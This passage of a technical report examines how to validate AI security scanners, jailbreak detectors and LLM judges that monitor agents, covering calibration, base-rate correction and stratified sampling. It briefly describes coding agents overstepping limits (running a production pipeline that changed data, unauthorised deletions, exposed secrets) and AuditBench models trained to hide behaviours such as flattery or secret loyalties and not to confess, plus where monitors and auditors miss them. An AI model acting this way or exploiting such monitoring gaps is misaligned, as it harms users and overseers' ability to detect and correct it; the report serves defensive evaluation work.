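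Validation also requires a minimum sample size. When $m\varepsilon$ is below about 1, the sample will probably contain one error or none, and no method can reliably detect even a calibration error as large as the error rate.

In this theory, calibration can't be estimated without labels. The same outputs could come from a perfectly calibrated model or a badly calibrated one, so in the worst case an estimate based on outputs alone is wrong by at least half the scale. Wang extends this conclusion to LLM judges, which seems too strong in practice. A judge with the right answer, or one that can run the code it is grading, has information that the proof leaves out.

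Active querying lets the tester audit a model with far fewer labels by choosing which confidence levels to examine. The tester spends half the labels on a grid of levels to find out whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at each. The rest measure the size of the gap where its direction is clear, so absolute values no longer turn noise into apparent error. The estimation error falls to about $\sqrt{\varepsilon/m}$, which does not depend on $L$. For an error rate of 10% and a tolerance of 0.02, the requirement drops from 12,500 labels to about 250, again ignoring constants. This approach suits scanners well because they can easily score a whole registry, and the tester can then pick components by score.

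The bound assumes that the labelled cases are independent draws from the population of interest, that the gap changes smoothly, and that the model's confidences cluster near its true accuracy. Many scanners break the smoothness assumption, because a 0.85 from one rule and a 0.86 from another may be unrelated. If a scanner issues only three or four distinct values, the tester can drop the cube-root formula and measure the share of true findings at each value.

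Wang tested the theory on five question-answering benchmarks. The largest, MMLU, has 14,042 questions. At an error rate of 16% and an estimated $L$ of 1.4, the smallest difference it can detect is about 0.028 for calibration, according to Wang (the formula gives 0.025), and 0.006 for accuracy. Across the benchmarks, the calibration floor ranged from 0.026 to 0.139. With 2,000 MMLU questions, active querying reduced the error to between 0.008 and 0.009 for all three models tested, although their values of $L$ differed.

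The abstract mentions 27 model-benchmark pairings, but the detailed results cover only 14. In one of those, a model gets every WinoGrande question wrong. This is hardly possible with two options per question, so the software probably misread the model's answers. $L$ is also hard to measure. One model's estimate of 1.41 has a 95% interval from 1.13 to 3.02. The formulas are a better guide to how the number of labels needed grows than to the exact number.

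### Estimating the base rate with an imperfect tool

A team seldom knows the base rate, but the share of components that a scanner flags, $r$, contains some information about it. This share is the denominator of Bayes' rule, $\pi s + (1-\pi)f$, and solving for $\pi$ gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which epidemiologists have used since 1978:

$$\pi = \frac{r - f}{s - f}$$

This calculation recovered the registry's base rate of 0.1% from a flag rate of 2.088% and a false-positive rate of 2%. If the false-positive rate were 1.5%, the same flag rate would imply a base rate of 0.66%, more than six times as high. Testing 3,000 sound components would not distinguish the two false-positive rates, because a sample of that size estimates a rate of 2% only to within half a percentage point. Estimating it to within 0.05 points takes about 300,000 sound components.

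The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) used 600 human-labelled model responses to check an automated system that detects successful jailbreaks. The system wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. The published rates imply only about eight false positives, so the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1% to 4.4%. If the system flagged 3% of ordinary traffic, correcting for both error rates would put the true share of jailbreaks at 0.9%, but the uncertainty in the false positive rate would allow anything from zero to 2.5%.

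With fewer labels, the formula can return impossible values. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a film catalogue, using a false-positive rate estimated from only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. Zhang and colleagues point out that the formula also fails for a gate that never flags anything, because its flag rate is zero however many faults there are.

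Error rates measured on one system may not hold for another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had one judge grade two models' answers to biology questions, and the difference $s - f$ was 0.382 for one model and 0.094 for the other. The correction divides any mistake in the error rates by this difference, so a difference of 0.094 magnifies the mistake about tenfold. When Fiedler used one set of calibration labels for both models, the corrected biology comparison confidently favoured the wrong model.

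Prediction-powered inference needs no separate estimates of sensitivity and the false-positive rate. Reviewers label a random sample of $m$ cases, and the analyst adjusts the overall flag rate by the average error in that sample:

$$\hat\pi = r + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(y_j - \hat y_j)$$

Here $y_j$ is 1 if case $j$ is faulty and $\hat y_j$ is 1 if the tool flagged it. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples this estimate varies less than the Rogan-Gladen one, provided the labelled cases come from the same population as the rest. If they come from a test set with a higher proportion of faulty cases, this estimate is biased, but Rogan-Gladen stays valid as long as the tool's two error rates are the same in the test set as in the rest.

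Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, tested the Rogan-Gladen correction on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. They estimated win rates for six models, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and treating the users' votes as the truth. In each of 100 trials, they used a random 10% of the votes to measure the judge's errors and the rest for testing. The raw estimates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the bias close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were between 0.18 and 0.27 wide, too wide to separate models of similar strength.

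Lee and colleagues also asked whether the judge was worth using, since the same people could have estimated the win rates directly. None of the seven judges they examined beat human labels alone on Chatbot Arena, but GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

The tool compares much worse with hand-checking when faults are rare. Under the variance formula for prediction-powered inference, correcting the scanner's flag rate in the registry gives an estimate with about 25 times the variance of one from hand-checking the same number of random components. The scanner starts to help only when the base rate is above about 3%. A refined version of the method avoids this increase in variance by giving the tool's output less weight when it is less informative. In the registry the best weight is about 0.04, and the scanner then reduces the variance by only 4%.

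*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that a judge is worthwhile only if the squared correlation between its verdicts and human ones is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The scanner's squared correlation is 0.79 on a test set with 20% faults and 0.04 in the registry. Arawjo's software does not report a corrected result based on fewer than 15 human labels.

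### Sampling the components without a flag

A scanner that adds little to a random sample can still be very useful for choosing what to sample. But checking only the components it flags measures its precision, not how many faults it missed. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that studies that confirm only positive results overestimate sensitivity, which medical researchers call verification bias. For example, doctors usually order a biopsy for prostate cancer only if a blood test is above some threshold, so they know little about cancers in men below it. If nobody checks the components a scanner didn't flag, every known fault is one it caught, and its measured sensitivity is 100%.

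Statistical corrections for verification bias need some checked negatives. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reports simulations in which these corrections fail when there are few false negatives, as is usual with rare faults.

The remedy is to divide the components into groups, called strata, and sample each at its own rate. If group $h$ contains $N_h$ of the $N$ components, and reviewers find $x_h$ faults among the $n_h$ they check, the estimated base rate is

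$$\hat\pi = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\cdot\frac{x_h}{n_h}$$

Suppose reviewers can check 2,400 of the registry's 100,000 components:

| Group | Components | Checked | Faults found | Estimated faults in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,088 | 400 | 17 | 89 |
| No flag, score near the threshold | 5,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 10 |
| No flag, low score | 92,912 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted total is 99 faults, or 0.1%. Without weights, the rate would be 0.8% (19 faults in 2,400 checks), because the reviewers focused on cases where faults were likely. A random sample of 2,400 would have contained two or three faults.

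The estimated sensitivity is 89 out of 99, or 90%, but the last row makes it uncertain. Reviewers found no faults in 1,000 checks there, and by the rule of three the fault rate could still be as high as 0.3%. That would mean about 279 faults in the group and a sensitivity of only 24%. Extra labels should therefore go to this large, apparently clean group. If reviewers checked 10,000 components there and found no faults, the upper limit would fall to 28 faults and the sensitivity would be at least 70%, ignoring sampling error in the other two groups. An audit can use the same design to compare bands of stated confidence.

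*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a sampling method that Pinterest runs every day to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. Each item's chance of selection depends on its views and a risk score, plus a small constant so that no item's chance is zero. The analysis weights each sampled item by the inverse of that chance. In three policy areas, this method found between 6 and 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone.

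The risk score does not have to be accurate for this to work. When Dobi and colleagues degraded it in a simulation, the intervals became up to 63% wider, but the estimates stayed almost unbiased. Relying too heavily on the score widened the intervals more. Raising it to the fourth power made them 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few unlikely finds carried very large weights.

Pinterest uses a language model to label the sampled items, and its mistakes add further error. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the model wrongly labels 0.1% of the rest as violations, about half of the violations it reports are false. Human reviewers with the same error rate who checked 10,000 low-scoring components in the registry would report about ten faults that do not exist. Weighting would turn those into 93, nearly doubling the estimated total. A second reviewer should therefore confirm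 every fault found among the unflagged components, which adds little work because there are so few such faults.

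## What stated confidence levels mean and how well they match accuracy

A score can be checked against verified cases only if it is clear what would make the score wrong. A stated probability is wrong if it doesn't match how often such findings are true, but there is no such test for a severity of 8 out of 10 or a grade of "above average". Many scores from AI risk tools are not probabilities, so the first step in checking one is to find out what kind of score it is.

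### What the numbers in tool reports measure

garak's main result is a measured frequency, the pass rate, which is the share of a model's replies in which a detector finds no failure. In garak's *FAQ*, the makers answer "No" to the question of whether the results have scientific validity. A higher pass rate is better, but the scores have no common scale, so comparing one probe's score with another's is meaningless.

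The rate also depends on whether one counts replies or prompts. Suppose each of five prompts gets five replies, and one reply in each set breaks the model's rules. Then 20% of the replies are failures, but every prompt produced a failure. garak's *Reporting* therefore describes a second measure, hit@k, which is the share of prompts that produce at least one failure in k attempts. Here hit@1 is 20% and hit@5 is 100%, and hit@5 matters more if attackers can retry.

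With 30 or more results, garak by default adds a 95% confidence interval to the failure rate. The interval accounts for sampling error, but it accounts for the detector's mistakes only if someone has measured them. Otherwise, it is calculated as if the detector were perfect. Suppose a detector catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of harmless replies, but no one has measured these rates. If 2.5% of a model's replies are failures, garak will report about 12%. With 500 replies, the interval would run from about 9% to 15%, which excludes the true rate of 2.5%.

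According to garak's documentation, NVIDIA has tested only some of garak's detectors against labelled replies. The choice of detector affects the results. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) found that in 22 of 25 attack categories, a second evaluator disagreed with garak's own on more than 5% of replies.

garak's *Calibration* uses the word for something other than agreement between probabilities and outcomes. The makers run the probes on a reference set of recent models and compute the mean and standard deviation of their pass rates. A new model's Z-score is its distance from that mean, in standard deviations. If the reference models pass 40% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, a model that passes 55% of the time gets +1.5. That counts as "much better than average", although the model fails 45% of the time. The Z-score is therefore a relative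 rank, and it can change when the makers choose different reference models.

The tool also converts the pass rate and the Z-score into grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), using boundaries that the makers set from experience. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* explains how to combine these grades into one score. The method takes the lower of the two grades for each probe and detector, then calculates the harmonic mean for each of the top two tiers of probes. It averages the two means, giving the top tier twice the weight of the second. A harmonic mean stays low if any of the grades is low. Grades of 5, 5 and 1 have an ordinary mean of 3.7 but a harmonic mean of 2.1, and if the second tier's mean were 4, the final score would be 2.8. One bad failure therefore remains visible, but the score is still a grade calculated from other grades. The makers warn that relying on it instead of the full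 report "is a security risk". They also expect the same model to score worse on later versions of the tool.

Comparing two models on what looks like the same measure can also mislead. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates are between unlike things or rely on measurements with low validity.

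LLM judges such as Petri's produce ratings, not probabilities, so a 6 does not mean a 60% chance. Meridian Labs also cautions that judges are "not perfectly calibrated across dimensions", so a 6 for sycophancy and a 6 for concerning behaviour may not be equally bad. Because judges are fairly consistent within one rubric, Meridian Labs advises users to keep the rubric fixed and compare scores between runs. Earlier Petri documentation advised users who write their own dimensions to read a sample of transcripts and compare them with the judge's scores. Users can also have a second model rescore the same transcripts, which shows where judges disagree but not which is right.

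Ratings between 0 and 1 are easy to mistake for probabilities. Strands Agents, a software kit for building and testing AI agents, has an LLM judge that rates simulated attacks from 0.0 to 1.0. According to Strands Agents' *Scoring attacks*, the rating describes how completely an attack achieved its goal, so a score of 0.5 would mean partial success rather than a 50% chance of success.

Skill scanners often report both a severity and a confidence. Only the confidence, such as the 95% on the Skill Scorer finding, has the form of a probability.

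### Judges that rate an agent's behaviour

The most direct test of risk scores from LLM judges is Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026). Sixteen models rated the severity of 2,904 coding-session transcripts from 1 to 10. The sessions were real, but an AI editing agent had inserted a fault into each: an exposed password or key, exposed personal data, an unauthorised deletion, an ignored instruction or some other security problem. The reference severity for each transcript came from a more elaborate pipeline of several models that had the details of the inserted fault.

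Severity scores can't be checked against an observed frequency, so Apollo Research measured their agreement with reference scores in two ways. Rank correlation measures how closely a judge's ordering of sessions by severity matches the reference ordering, with 1 being an exact match. Mean absolute error measures how far the judge's scores are from the reference scores on average. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rank correlation, at 0.90. GPT-5.5 had a mean absolute error of 0.90 points, and Opus 4.8's was about the same.

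These good averages combine some very different decisions. In one session, an agent asked to fix a bug and write tests ran a whole production pipeline, which changed production data. In another, an agent saved a website token in a configuration file, but that kind of token is public by design.

| Judge | Production run (reference 8) | Public token (reference 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
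| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

With a threshold of 7, Opus 4.8 would miss the production run and GPT-5.5 would flag both sessions. Lowering the threshold to 5 would correct the results for Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but GPT-5.4 would then flag both sessions. No threshold can separate the two sessions for GPT-5.5 or Sonnet 4.6, because each gave both the same score. The differences between judges were partly systematic. Claude models often recognised a violation but discounted it when the work looked local or internal, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 discounted violations least. A team that switches judges therefore has to choose its threshold again.

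Averaging the scores of different models worked better than asking one model several times, because repeated answers from one model share its bias. Averaging helps less when the models come from the same developer. The errors of two Claude models had a correlation of up to 0.78. At that correlation, averaging two models with equal error variance removes only 11% of the variance, compared with half if their errors were independent. The three-model combination with the smallest error came from three companies and was off by 0.82 points on average, only slightly better than GPT-5.5 alone. That gain is probably exaggerated, because Apollo Research chose the combination on the same transcripts it used to measure the error.

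The reference severities also came from language models. Apollo Research adjusted the pipeline until it matched the researchers' intuitions in 99 of 100 hand-checked cases, but a judge could still do well by sharing the pipeline's biases. The researchers chose the faults and their severities, so the results don't show how often an ordinary session would get a high score.

Judging whether an agent has finished its task is not risk scoring, but it has a ground truth that doesn't depend on another model's opinion. Sumyk and Kosovan tested five vision-language models as auditors on three sets of desktop tasks. This table gives each auditor's accuracy, followed by its Brier score:

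| Auditor | macOSWorld (macOS) | Windows Agent Arena (Windows) | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91%, 0.058 | 71%, 0.091 | 77%, 0.074 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89%, 0.063 | 75%, 0.099 | 79%, 0.081 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 87%, 0.105 | 68%, 0.167 | 73%, 0.141 |
| InternVL-2-8B | 85%, 0.097 | 69%, 0.142 | 72%, 0.118 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 82%, 0.112 | 66%, 0.159 | 68%, 0.134 |

All five models are now old, so the drop in accuracy from macOS to Windows is more informative than the absolute figures. An auditor that is 90% accurate on one operating system may be less than 75% accurate on another.

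Sumyk and Kosovan read the low Brier scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a sign of good calibration, but those scores are hard to reconcile with the accuracies. Suppose a perfectly calibrated auditor states a probability $p$ that a task is done, and answers "done" whenever $p$ is at least 0.5. Its chance of being wrong, $e$, is the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$, so it is never more than a half. Its expected squared error is then

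$$p(1-p) = e(1-e) \ge \frac{e}{2}$$

Over many tasks, the auditor's Brier score should therefore be at least half its error rate. GPT-4o was wrong on 29% of the Windows tasks, which would make the minimum 0.145, but its Brier score is 0.091. Eight of the ten scores for Windows and Linux are below this minimum. Sumyk and Kosovan don't specify the threshold used for the verdicts, and a value other than 0.5 could explain the low scores. If the threshold was 0.5, the probabilities can't have been well calibrated. The ± values published with the scores don't settle the matter, because they are far too small to be the spread across tasks that the study defines.

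The auditors also disagreed with one another. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was 0.76 on macOS, 0.71 on Linux and 0.66 on Windows, and it was lower for most other pairs. Even 0.66 is high for two auditors that were wrong on 29% and 25% of the Windows tasks. If "done" and "not done" verdicts were about equally common, both auditors were wrong on roughly 18% of those tasks, compared with 7% if their errors had been independent. A second auditor's agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears. Disagreement may be more useful, since it can identify tasks whose outcome a final screenshot doesn't show, such as a change to a hidden setting. A team could send those tasks to a person.

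### Models' confidence in their own work

A model that estimates how likely its own code is to be secure is doing something close to risk scoring, but on its own output. Siddiq and colleagues tested three models on 100 security-sensitive Python tasks. Each model wrote 20 programs per task at each of six temperatures, which control how random its output is, and then gave its confidence that each program was secure. A program counted as secure if it passed its functional tests and withstood every test attack.

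| Model | Secure programs | Calibration error (ECE) | Insecure with confidence of 0.8 or more | ECE among working programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 14% | 0.46 | 34% | 0.29 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 17% | 0.25 | 18% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 6% | 0.41 | 38% | 0.29 |

All three models were overconfident, and their stated confidence levels scored worse than a constant would have. GPT-4o-mini's Brier score was 0.38, while giving every program a confidence of 14% would have scored about 0.12.

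The fourth column is a share of all programs, not of the high-confidence ones. Siddiq and colleagues confuse the two when they write that GPT-4o-mini's code is insecure about 33% of the time at high confidence. The real figure must be at least 71%, because even if all of the secure programs (14% of the total) had a confidence of at least 0.8, the high-confidence group would contain 34 insecure programs for every 14 secure ones. The same calculation gives at least 51% for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 86% for Qwen3-Coder-Next. A rule that accepted code with a stated confidence of 0.8 or higher would mostly let through insecure programs.

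Part of the error comes from a mismatch between the question and the ground truth. The researchers told the model to assume that the code passed its functional tests and asked whether it was secure, but then counted every program that failed those tests as insecure. A model could thus answer the question correctly and still look overconfident. The last column includes only programs that worked, which removes this problem and reduces calibration error by 31% to 39%. Well over half of the error remains, so the models are still overconfident, but less than the headline figures suggest. The drawback of this filter is that it discards between 46% and 86% of the programs.

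Other ways of obtaining a confidence level also had faults. Confidence based on the probabilities of individual tokens, the pieces of text that a model generates, was 0.8 or more for almost every insecure program. Token probabilities measure how predictable the text is, and insecure code can be very predictable. Asking GPT-4o-mini to list possible weaknesses before giving a number reduced its calibration error to about 0.07 at the highest temperature. But only 12% of those programs were secure, so a model could achieve a low calibration error by giving every program a low number. GPT-4o-mini's Brier score was 0.12, about the same as if it had stated 12% every time.

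Calibration was worse on 125 tasks that required models to repair security holes in real software projects. The average calibration error was between 0.60 and 0.89, depending on the model and on which of the study's two sets of averages one uses. Many patches again counted as insecure only because they didn't build. Among patches that built, the error was about 0.50 to 0.52 for all three models.

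Newer models are also overconfident when they answer exam questions. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) asked models for an answer, a short justification and a probability from 1 to 100 that the answer was correct. They used 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, and 1,000 from MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images. On the image questions, all eight models were overconfident on average. Claude Sonnet 5's stated confidence was 10.1 points above its accuracy, and the largest gap was 59.6 points. More confident answers were usually more accurate, though, so the probabilities were useful for ranking answers even when they were too high.

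These question-answering results show that a current model's stated percentage needs checking, but they can't be used to correct a scanner's percentages. Exam questions have one right answer, and the models were right between 27% and 64% of the time on the image questions, whereas only one in a thousand of the components a scanner checks may be faulty.

### Using confidence to choose what to check

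Stated confidence can guide human checking if it ranks cases well, even if it is inaccurate as a probability. Choi and colleagues used bands of stated confidence as the groups in the stratified sampling described earlier. Confidence only sorts the answers into groups, so the estimate stays unbiased even if answers in the "80% to 100%" band are right only half the time.

They tested the method on answers from GPT-5.5, whose true accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 80.54%. With 200 checked answers, the estimate's typical error was 2.46 percentage points when checks were spread across the confidence bands in proportion to their size. When every band got the same number of checks, the error was 4.56 points, because the high-confidence bands held most of the answers but got too few checks. The standard formula gives about 2.8 points for 200 answers picked at random. Proportional sampling was therefore as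 accurate as checking about 50 more random answers, while equal sampling did no better than checking about 75 random answers in total.

When faults are rare, proportional sampling is no longer good enough. The most precise division, known as Neyman allocation, gives group $j$ a number of checks in proportion to

$$\pi_j\sqrt{\theta_j(1-\theta_j)}$$

where $\pi_j$ is the group's share of all cases and $\theta_j$ is the share of its cases that are faulty (or, for exam answers, correct). On GPT-5.5's answers this reduced the error only to 2.41 points. In the registry from the running example, it makes a large difference. The scanner flags 2% of the components, and 4.3% of those are faulty, compared with about 0.01% of the rest. The formula assigns roughly 30% of the checks to the flagged 2%, and the variance of the estimated base rate is then about a fifth of what random checking would give.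 Checking in proportion to group size would reduce it by only 4%. The team has to guess the fault rates before it starts, but a small pilot can provide rough values.

The alternative is to have a second model judge every answer and spend the human labels on measuring its mistakes. Choi and colleagues worked out when this saves labels. Let $\theta$ be the share of answers that are right, $s$ the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and $a$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If the judge can grade as many answers as needed, then the labels needed for random checking, divided by the labels needed to calibrate the judge, are

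$$\eta = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)(s-a)^2}{\left[\theta\sqrt{s(1-s)}+(1-\theta)\sqrt{a(1-a)}\right]^2}$$

Using the judge saves human labels only if $\eta$ is above 1. When eight models graded one another's MMLU-Pro answers, only six of the 56 pairings met that condition. None did on the image questions, where GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of right answers but also 40% of wrong ones. For a model that is right half the time, those rates give an $\eta$ of 0.27, so calibrating the judge would take almost four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly.

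High accuracy doesn't prevent this. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it graded GPT-5.5's answers, but a judge that accepted everything would have been right about 81% of the time. Its $\eta$ was only 0.25. The best pairing was GPT-5.5 grading a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, with an $\eta$ of 1.45. The calculation favours the judge because it leaves out the cost of running it and the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to measure its two error rates. Once Choi and colleagues included the running cost, the best pairing saved money if a human label cost more than about $0.09, but the weakest of the six saved money only if a label cost more than $21.55.

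### Recalibrating a score

One way to recalibrate a score is temperature scaling, which has nothing to do with the temperature setting for generating text. It divides the logarithm of the odds by a single number $T$:

$$\log\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{1}{T}\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Temperature scaling with $T = 2$ turns a stated 0.9 into 0.75 and 0.99 into 0.91, which helps if a model is overconfident at both ends of the scale. But it leaves 0.5 unchanged, so it can't correct a scanner that was tuned on a test set with 20% faults and then run on a registry where a score of 0.5 should mean 0.4%. Platt scaling can, because it multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and then adds a fitted constant, which is the adjustment a change of base rate requires.

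Isotonic regression turns scores or ratings into probabilities, such as the probability that a reviewer would confirm a problem. It assumes only that a higher score should never receive a lower probability. Suppose a judge rates 100 agent runs 6, another 100 runs 7 and another 100 runs 8, and reviewers confirm problems in 10, 30 and 20 of them, respectively. The method gives a rating of 6 a probability of 10%. Because a rating of 8 can't get a lower probability than a 7, it pools those two groups and gives both ratings 25%, so the probability rises in steps as the rating increases.

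All three methods normally need labelled cases from the setting where the team will use the score. Temperature scaling fits one number and can work with the fewest cases. Isotonic regression generally needs the most, because the height of each step depends on the cases within it. In the ten-skill example from the start, both skills marked 0.95 were faulty, so isotonic regression would change 0.95 to 1. But with only two cases, the true share of faulty skills could be as low as 22% at 95% confidence. When faults are rare, even a large labelled set can contain too few of them to estimate the heights of the upper steps.

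Even with plenty of labels, recalibration can't separate cases that have the same score. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, divide the average squared error of a recalibrated score into three parts:

$$\text{squared error} = N + I + M$$

Here $N$ is randomness that none of the available information could predict, $I$ is the variation among cases that share a score, and $M$ is the error in the mapping from scores to probabilities. Recalibration changes only $M$. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, but only 80% are right, and all the mistakes confuse minutes with hours. Changing 0.9 to 0.8 removes the calibration error but lowers the squared error only from 0.17 to 0.16. The rest would disappear if the score accounted for the type of question. A scanner whose false alarms nearly all concern penetration-testing skills would have the same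 weakness. A separate rule for those skills would help a reviewer more than a better-calibrated probability on every flag.

Dey and colleagues also propose a way to recalibrate scores in a new setting that has no labels yet. They use labelled cases from the old setting to train a "probe", a second model that predicts whether an answer is right and can use information that the score leaves out. They then run the probe on unlabelled cases from the new setting and fit an isotonic curve from the original scores to the probe's predictions. After that, they need only the curve. The probe's errors do no harm if they average to zero among cases with the same score, but a constant error shifts the curve by the same amount.

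They tested this on question answering, not risk scoring. The method used 500 labelled questions from the old setting and 500 unlabelled ones from the new, and its squared error was 4.9% to 16.4% lower than that of ordinary isotonic regression on the old labels. The tests covered two small models and changes in difficulty, task and subject. When the probe was available at the time of use, using its own predictions was better still in all six cases. In a later test on harder mathematics problems, one model's score improved and the other's didn't clearly change.

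This method works poorly when the base rate drops. A probe trained where 20% of components are faulty would give predictions that are consistently too high in a registry where only 0.1% are faulty. A team would have to correct the probe for the new base rate before using it there.

Because a repair can make a score worse, Dey and colleagues test it on new labelled cases before adopting it. For case $j$, let $D_j$ be the squared error of the repaired score minus that of the original, and let $B$ be the largest size this difference could have. The test computes

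$$E = \frac{W_1 + \dots + W_K}{K}, \qquad W_k = \prod_{j=1}^{n}\left(1 - \frac{\lambda_k D_j}{B}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of new cases and $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_K$ are stakes between 0 and 1 that the team fixes in advance. The formula works like a series of bets that the repair is better, starting with one dollar. Each case where the repaired score is closer to the truth increases the money, and each case where it is further away reduces it. If the repair is really no better, the expected sum never exceeds one dollar, so the chance of reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%. A team with one candidate repair would adopt it when $E$ reached 20. In 47,400 replays with stored data, this test adopted a real improvement 43% of the time, compared with 15% for an older method.

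More accurate probabilities don't guarantee better decisions. Siddiq and colleagues fitted calibrators on 50 of their coding tasks and used them on the other 50 to select programs for automatic repair. The calibrated scores could identify risky code, but the models could rarely fix it. At most 2.4% of the selected programs became secure, and for two of the three models the process broke about 69% of the programs that had worked.

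Recalibrating a score can also change how many cases pass a fixed threshold. In one of the mathematics tests by Dey and colleagues, the penalty for a review was a tenth of the penalty for accepting a wrong answer, so answers were accepted if their confidence was at least 0.9. Recalibration moved one model's highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516. Because isotonic regression had given a large block of answers that same top score, the share accepted without review fell from 73% to zero. Before switching to a recalibrated score, a team should count how many past cases would cross its threshold.

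## Tests on systems with known faults

The easiest way to get cases with known labels is to create the faults. A tester plants a fault in a model, a skill or an agent's run, or collects examples that somebody has already confirmed. The tester then adds sound cases as controls, runs the tool on everything and counts the right and wrong flags. The labels are about as certain as labels can be, because the tester knows what is in each case before running the tool. But planted faults may not resemble real ones, and faults are far more common in the test than in use. The controls may also differ so much from the faulty cases that almost any tool could tell them apart.

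In an early study of this kind, *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) checked the graders inside four scanners. They ran garak, Giskard, Microsoft's PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval against four language models, labelled more than a thousand replies by hand, and compared the labels with each scanner's verdicts. Garak, which then relied mainly on string matching, had the largest margin of error, at 26%. Brokman and colleagues equate this with a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. PyRIT, which used a language model as its grader, had the lowest error. These figures describe the 2024 versions of the tools.

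### Hidden behaviours planted in models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares tools for auditing agents by testing them on whole models with planted faults. Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to show one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations, others from invented documents that described it. Each was then trained, by one of two methods, not to confess. The 14 behaviours and four training recipes give 56 models.

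The auditing agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model until the agent has generated 25,000 tokens. It then lists ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeds if an LLM judge finds the true behaviour among them. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on every model with each set of tools.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
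| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal signals towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Batches of replies whose opening words the agent's side supplies | 51.6% |
| Batches of messages that the model writes in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Batches of plain text that the model continues | 58.0% |

In the three best set-ups, a helper model writes a varied batch of prompts and the agent gets all the results at once. Without the helper, the same three techniques scored about 35%, no better than ordinary chat. Petri's transcripts lowered the overall rate but helped agents find some behaviours. Agents with the transcripts found undue deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for agents using ordinary chat.

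The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the fault got into the model. With batches of plain text, the agent succeeded in 87% and 83% of audits on the two groups of models that had learned from documents. The overall rate was 58%, which implies a rate of only about 31% for models that had learned from conversations. The rate could be different again for a behaviour that emerged by accident in ordinary training, because neither method would have produced it.

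None of these figures is a false-positive rate, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour. The agent is told to identify a planted behaviour and must always give ten guesses, so all ten would be wrong for a model without one. Even a successful audit can include nine wrong guesses. If every successful audit included exactly one correct guess, 5.8% of the guesses in the best set-up would be correct.

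Some successes may also be luck. Guessing the same ten of the 14 behaviours every time would succeed on 71% of the models without any audit. The agent doesn't know which behaviours are in the benchmark, but it might name flattery or self-promotion for almost any model. Running it on unmodified copies of Llama would show how often that happens. Measuring a false-positive rate would also require letting the agent answer that it found nothing.

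### Malicious skills from many collections

For agent skills, testers can include malicious examples from real registries alongside invented ones. In *Malicious SkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) merged 13 public sources and found 34 texts labelled both malicious and benign. In one source, the same spreadsheet skill was labelled malicious in two records and benign in two others, apparently because the label described the surrounding test set-up. They removed all 34 texts, which left 7,505 malicious skills and 2,235 benign ones, a base rate of 77% malicious.

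They ran three scanners on the full set and also reported results for a subset from three of the sources:

| Scanner | Recall, full set | False-positive rate, full set | Recall, subset | False-positive rate, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 6.4% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillFortify | 56.6% | 45.1% | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| SkillSpector | 3.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Each scanner received only the skill's main instruction file, without any scripts, and SkillSpector ran without its language model. The complete tools might catch much more.

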